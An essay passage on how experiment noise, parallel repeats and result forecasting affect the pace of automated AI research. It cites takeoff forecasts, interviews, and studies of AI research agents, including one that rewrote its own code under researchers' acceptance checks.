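Several forecasts of AI progress treat experiments as the main bottleneck. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), an AI system speeds up research coding about 100-fold but progress in AI algorithms only about fivefold, partly because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed also named experiment running time as the main constraint. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took 67–83% of the time AI agents needed to produce a paper.

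Repeats of an experiment don't depend on each other, so they can run side by side. With enough processors, 16 runs of each of two recipes take no longer than one run. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measured how well short experiments run in parallel. Ten agents completed 18.15 training trials an hour, compared with 2.26 for a single agent, which is 80% of the ideal tenfold speed-up. Repeats need less coordination than those agents, which had to share their findings.

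Noise therefore mainly increases the need for parallel computing, which is the easiest kind to expand. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any of them, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly note that more time on the same hardware allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

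Trammell also argues that repeating research is mostly worthless, because a second copy of an idea adds nothing. Repeating a training run with a new seed is a partial exception, since its result is new information, but the benefit of each further run shrinks quickly. The second run reduces the error of the average by 29%, and the seventeenth by only 3%.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that experiments might not slow down a very capable AI much, because many fast but unreliable tests run in parallel can sometimes be as reliable as one slow test. If the tests' errors are independent, the average of nine tests that are each three times as noisy as the slow one would be as reliable as the slow one. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the fast tests share. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that some techniques fail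 in small models and succeed in large ones, and repeating the small experiment would only make researchers more certain of the wrong answer.

Noise does slow research down when the processors are busy, because parallel repeats then delay other experiments. Another interviewee said that experiments already wait in a queue for computing power. In that case, running every idea four times means testing a quarter as many ideas in the same period. Laboratories can limit the slowdown by repeating runs only when necessary. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures seed noise first, tries each change with one seed, and adds a second only if the first result is inconclusive. This saves computing power but adds some waiting.

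If a company can afford its largest training run only once, it can't run repeats in parallel and has to rely on forecasts from smaller runs.

A false win can delay research even when processors are plentiful, because later steps build on it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI research agent rewrite its own code for eight days. The agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. Each accepted rewrite became the version that the agent edited next, so the researchers warn that a single noisy comparison could derail the rest of the search. Repeating the comparison before accepting a rewrite uses extra computing power once, but accepting a bad rewrite can waste many rounds that have to run one after another.

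Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent was better at making further improvements than an agent designed by humans. Over three runs each, the agents' final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better. The researchers could have done more runs in parallel but considered them too expensive.

Forecasting can save calendar time in a way that repeating runs can't, because a forecast is available before the experiment ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland list predicting an experiment's result before it runs as a possible training task for future AI researchers. TasteVal provides some early evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the 95% range of 0.86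 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement, and the extra thinking may have helped in ways other than better predictions.
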